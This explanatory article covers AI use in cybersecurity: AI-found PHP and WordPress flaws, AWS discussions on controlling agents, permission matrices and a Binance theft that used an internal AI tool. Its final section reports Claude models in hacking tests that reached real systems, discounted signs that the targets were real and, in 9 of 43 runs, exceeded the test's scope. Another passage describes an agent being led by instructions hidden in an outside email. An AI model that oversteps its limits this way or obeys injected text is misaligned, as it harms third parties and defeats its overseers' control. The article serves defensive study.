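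Brandwine also prefers small, focused agents and sees AI as an aid to people, not a way to automate everything. Herzog's team had reached a similar view by experiment. In TechRadar's *Threat actors have a goal in mind*, she said that agents designed to mimic humans had worked less well than agents that each did one specific job.

In her April 2026 post, she still called human judgement essential. She also reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview needed less guidance from AWS engineers than earlier models and had found further improvements to make in important AWS code. Other AI tools were already reviewing that code continuously, so they must have missed some of these improvements.

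### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in its programming language, which runs nearly 70% of websites. An attacker could have used them to take control of a web server without a password. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Google's Wiz team said it found the flaws independently some weeks later, with models from OpenAI and Google.

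Calif's *php2shell* (2026) recounts that someone reported the underlying memory problem in 2020 and that a professional audit found it again in 2024. It stayed unfixed because nobody proved that an attacker could exploit it. Earlier AI-assisted audits had not exposed the danger either. Calif's researchers knew of a related flaw from 2004, asked questions based on it and had their first result within days.

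Calif concluded that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, while OpenAI presented the discovery as evidence of what AI can do for defenders. Each explanation suits the company offering it, but the earlier failures suggest both the experts and the model were needed.

Schmidt had expected AI to remove the easy faults and leave the hard ones to people, but the PHP flaws were hard. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Wiz as saying that showing how to exploit them took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". Experts contributed much less in another case, in which the security firm Searchlight Cyber adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem and used it to have GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra examine WordPress, a popular program for building websites. The model found a critical flaw and a way to exploit it in just over ten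 hours, for about $25, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. AI can therefore solve some hard technical problems too, although the PHP audit shows that an expert who knows where to look can still make the difference.

People also still do much of the work that follows a discovery. Sabin notes that many AI-generated reports of flaws have turned out to be minor bugs or false alarms, and somebody has to sort through them. The programme behind the PHP audit, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), has security engineers review the findings to avoid adding to the software maintainers' workload.

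The PHP case went wrong at this later stage. Krazit (2026) reported in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready and almost succeeded. Many site owners took their websites offline and waited. A more capable model would not have helped keep the flaws secret, and it would have let attackers who heard about them exploit them faster.

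If AI finds flaws faster than engineers can confirm and fix them, many of the 600 or 700 hours Schmidt hopes to save will go to repairs before anyone can start the wider and deeper reviews he plans.

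## Episodes on controlling AI agents

An AI assistant that only answers questions can reveal something it shouldn't, but an agent can also send a message, change a record or make a payment, so a company has to control its actions as well as its answers. Rodgers discussed this with Mike Britton in August 2025. Britton, a former CISO, is chief information officer of Abnormal AI, which sells software that uses AI to stop malicious email. He runs both IT and security, and when the two teams disagree, he can tell them, "you guys all work for me. Get along." The full conversation appears in AWS's *AI Agents*.

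### Staff who have already signed up

Britton doesn't think a security team can deal with new AI tools by blocking them all, because an employee can start using one with just an email address, often without a credit card. He wants colleagues to come to him when they have a problem to solve, before they choose a product. His team then helps them test tools quickly, drop the ones that fail and work out the return. He judges the return by how long a tool takes to introduce and what it changes in practice, as well as its cost. He sees himself as an adviser to the business and pushes back when his own staff start by saying no.

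Some people's requests will still be refused. Britton complained about "8,000 versions of everything" on the market and does not want to run five versions of the same product. If five departments each use a different note-taking program, four will probably have to switch. But they will have an approved program to switch to, so they will have less reason to keep using their old ones in secret.

This approach needs a team that answers quickly. Britton has built a team of about 75 people in IT and security. A company with three security staff can't help with every trial, and may do better to approve a short list of tools and block the rest. Britton's advice to "fail fast" is also risky for a trial that uses real customer records.

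Britton acknowledged that many companies are more cautious about AI than his own. Abnormal's founders had dropped "AI" from the company's original name because buyers found the idea too new and scary, and later restored it. Britton ended by urging CISOs not to be Luddites and to look at younger vendors that use AI to disrupt the market, a group that includes Abnormal.

Shadow AI was also the subject of a September 2025 episode with Jacob DePriest of 1Password, one of the guests whose companies have commercial agreements with AWS. 1Password's *The future of authentication and identity security and why it matters now*, a write-up of a different interview with him, describes agents as "a new type of user to secure". The company sells products for securing agents, but agents do make shadow AI more dangerous. An unapproved chatbot receives only what an employee gives it, while an unapproved agent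 connected to her mailbox may be able to read every message, and may keep running after she has forgotten about the agent.

### Defence at machine speed

Britton said that attackers use AI, though not exclusively and probably not as their main tool. He compared them to marketers, who have perhaps a hundred AI products to help them write emails people will open and answer. Attackers can use the same products. If attackers move at machine speed, he said, "I'm going to lose that battle if I'm still moving at human speed." He wants his defences to assess a situation and decide as quickly as the attacker does.

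Email suits this argument because a malicious message can reach thousands of employees before an analyst reads it. But a fast system can also make mistakes quickly, and if it wrongly locks a payroll account on the last day of the month, nobody gets paid. In the 2026 AWS post *Agentic security*, Gee Rittenhouse, who leads the company's work on agentic security, proposes a compromise in which software contains some kinds of behaviour immediately and refers others to a person.

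Adam Marré, Arctic Wolf's CISO and a former FBI cybercrime investigator, seems to have taken a similar position. According to AWS's description of his September 2025 episode, he gave advice on using AI in security operations "without replacing human judgment".

Rodgers told theCUBE the same month that AWS could perhaps automate much of the work of its most junior SOC analysts. Instead, many of its tools guide them by listing the checks to make and the reports to file, because AWS wants its future senior investigators to know how to fix problems by hand. Avant, who ran the SOC, had put more emphasis on taking people out of routine work. A company that followed only his advice might save money for several years before noticing that it had no junior analysts to promote to senior roles.

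### Who is doing what, and when

Britton's worries about agents begin with how they connect. He mentioned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data, and A2A, which lets agents communicate with one another. When agents talk to agents, he said, "your humans are out of the loop". He also wonders whether tools and agents connected to the same data will respect access limits, and whether data will spill from one to another. Another CISO had asked him how to tell when a supplier suddenly switches on agents in software the company already uses.

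Rodgers replied that this was a very old problem, "who is doing what when", except that the actor is no longer human. Britton said it also brought new challenges but didn't offer a solution.

Rodgers's question is worth asking about each of Britton's worries, but is harder to answer for some than for others. A company can check what a connected tool may read, as it would for an employee. It can't check an agent that it doesn't know exists, so it needs contracts that require suppliers to announce new agents and keep them turned off until the company agrees. When one agent asks a second to ask a third to make a payment, the third agent's log may identify only the second, so the company can see what happened and when, but not who originally requested the payment.

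Rodgers explained his view more fully in an interview with theCUBE. AWS sponsored the interview but had no editorial control over it, according to the disclosure in SiliconANGLE's *AWS bets on risk-based cybersecurity to balance control and agility* (2025). Rodgers said that an agent is "really no different" from a human or system account once the company has defined what it may do. Least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires, still applies. So do entitlement reviews, in which a company regularly checks who has access to what.

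He expects agents to start with specific jobs and narrow permissions, then get more permissions as monitoring shows that they do what the company intended. He thinks the company should revisit its rules if the records show that an agent also did things nobody expected. He would not predict whether a person would always be involved.

Rodgers also argued that guardrails help a business move faster. If the security team automates its checks and gives developers system images that are already secure, developers can spend more time on features and release them sooner. His example was Bedrock Guardrails, an AWS product that can remove personal data and check for false answers. He gave no measurements, but the argument is plausible. For example, a shop that limits an agent to refunds of up to £50 knows the most each mistake can cost, so it can let the agent issue them after a much shorter trial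 than it would need without the limit.

Amy Herzog's March 2026 episode explains why agents demand "a rethink of identity", according to AWS's description, which seems to contradict Rodgers. Rittenhouse's post suggests that both can be right, because the principles remain but each agent needs its own identity, temporary credentials limited to its task, and a record that links every action to whoever authorised it. Schmidt also argued for separate identities in his interview with Pascal Bornet, according to AWS's description.

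Suppose Priya, the payroll employee from the salary example, lets an agent work under her login. Somebody downloads the whole salary file, and the download is logged under her name. An investigator can't tell whether Priya, the agent or a thief with her password did it. If the agent has its own identity, the log can list both the agent and Priya as the person it was working for. If the agent's access also expires when the monthly payroll is finished, it can't open the file for most of the month.

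Entitlement reviews need to change more than Rodgers suggested. An agent that takes one action a minute takes about 130,000 actions between quarterly reviews. Rittenhouse also points out that the same prompt can produce an acceptable response one time and a forbidden one the next, so a single successful test proves little. He recommends continuous monitoring and names an AWS product that provides it.

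Reviewers who examine permissions one at a time can also miss a dangerous combination. Priya's agent might need to read email from outside the company, open the salary file and send messages. With all three permissions, it could obey an instruction hidden in a stranger's email and send the salaries out. Rittenhouse advises against giving any one component access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The company could use one agent to read outside email and another, with no access to that email, to handle payroll.

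### Matching controls to autonomy

AWS published a guide to these choices, the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix, on 21 November 2025. The earlier matrix sorted uses of generative AI by how much of the model and data a company owns. Brown sorts agents by agency (what they may do) and autonomy (how freely they may act without a person's approval). The example throughout is an agent that arranges meetings.

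| Scope | How the agent arranges a meeting | Some of the controls it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | It finds free times, and a person books one | Read-only access to the systems it needs |
| 2. Prescribed agency | It suggests a time and sends the invitation after a person approves | Proof of the approver's identity and a record of each decision |
| 3. Supervised agency | A person asks for a meeting, and it chooses a time and books it | An identity for the agent and a full log of its actions |
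| 4. Full agency | It learns from a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet again, and books the session unasked | Continuous checks for unusual behaviour and automatic containment |

The matrix fits Rodgers's advice to widen permissions gradually. A company could run the meeting agent in scope 2 for a month, count how often people reject its suggestions, and move it to scope 3 if rejections are rare.

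Brown notes that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse, but the two increase together across the four scopes. An agent that could change every record in a bank but needs approval for each change doesn't obviously fit any of them. A company should therefore rate agency and autonomy separately. Less than a month after AWS published the original matrix, *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposed a version with more dimensions.

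Like the earlier matrix, this one leaves out the stakes. A scope 4 agent that books the wrong room causes less trouble than a scope 2 agent that pays the wrong supplier after a careless approval. People approve carelessly when they get too many requests. A manager who spends 20 seconds on each of 300 daily requests needs 100 minutes a day, and will soon be tempted to approve them unread.

In another post, AWS recommends putting the agent in a "security box" of fixed controls that limit which tools and data it can reach. The matrix serves as a guide to how strict those controls should be. Because the controls are outside the model, AWS says, nobody can get past them by manipulating the model. This is better than relying on instructions in a prompt, but the controls must have no gaps and must detect when an intruder is using an employee's account. Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how these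 requirements can go unmet.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency worth $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance traced the attack to June, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. The attackers deceived two employees and compromised their computers. On 20 October they used a compromised computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of the computers of two developers who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold the cryptocurrency. Nine days later they began the theft, using one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials.

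On this account, the intruders in the theft used the AI tool from inside the company, and it helped them reach people with more power than the employee whose computer they had. The report does not suggest that the tool pursued a goal of its own or ignored its instructions. The Korea Times does not report what permissions the tool had, so it is unclear whether stricter ones would have stopped the intruders. A company with a similar tool should still ask whether a request from one employee's computer can change anything on a colleague's.

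Binance had already applied least privilege to its wallets by giving only a limited number of engineers direct access. This left fewer people worth attacking but didn't protect the engineers who had access. The answer to Rodgers's question about who is doing what and when would also have been misleading, because logs record a thief's actions under the name of the account's owner.

According to AWS's description of his March 2026 episode, Bedrock Data security chief George Gerchow argued for reviving defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one failure does not expose everything. The layers have to be able to fail independently. For example, requiring two developers to approve a transfer gives little protection if the same intruder controls both their accounts. A cap on hourly withdrawals that no developer can lift would still limit the losses.

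The theft supports only part of Britton's argument about speed. The attackers emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes, too fast for a committee to respond. But they had already controlled the developers' computers for nine days, long enough for people to notice. After Binance received an alert, unauthorised transfers continued until nearly four hours after the theft began. This was partly because staff had to create new procedures for revoking the attackers' permissions, so having a procedure ready would have helped more than faster detection.

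Gerchow's episode is the last to name Rodgers as host in the podcast's listings up to 26 May 2026, so Rodgers's series had not returned to agents by then. In September, AWS's page for security leaders still listed Britton's interview first.

### Models that left the test

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a different kind of failure. In four tests of their hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. As is normal for such tests, the models also lacked the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

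The open connection was a failure of access control. Closing it would have kept the models from reaching the real systems, whatever they tried. The models' own conduct once connected was a separate problem. Anthropic found that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they were doing.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) divides the blame similarly, between a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The false briefing partly excuses the conduct, because a model that attacks what it believes is a simulation is doing as it was told. The excuse is weaker once the model has seen signs that the target is real.

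The incidents also show how hard it is to follow Rodgers's advice to review what agents have done. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It didn't discover a fourth, from January 2026, until August or later because the search had missed a set of transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and software picked out 9.2 million for closer review. No human team could have read that many, so Anthropic had to rely on one of its own models, Claude, to check its other models. The search found no other case as serious.

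In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain what happened. The institute again ran the model without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. It had internet access in the other 34 runs too, so access alone does not explain the difference. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

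That result is a problem for the idea that an agent can earn wider permissions through good behaviour. If every run carried the same 9-in-43 risk, independently of the others, the model would have about a 31% chance of completing five runs without an incident, and a company that required only five clean runs would then give it more access. An office agent with its safeguards on should misbehave far less often, but a rarer fault takes more runs to find. If an agent goes out of bounds once in 1,000 tasks, it has about a 90% chance of completing 100 without a problem. The company should therefore base the agent's limits on the worst it could do with its access, even when its record is clean.
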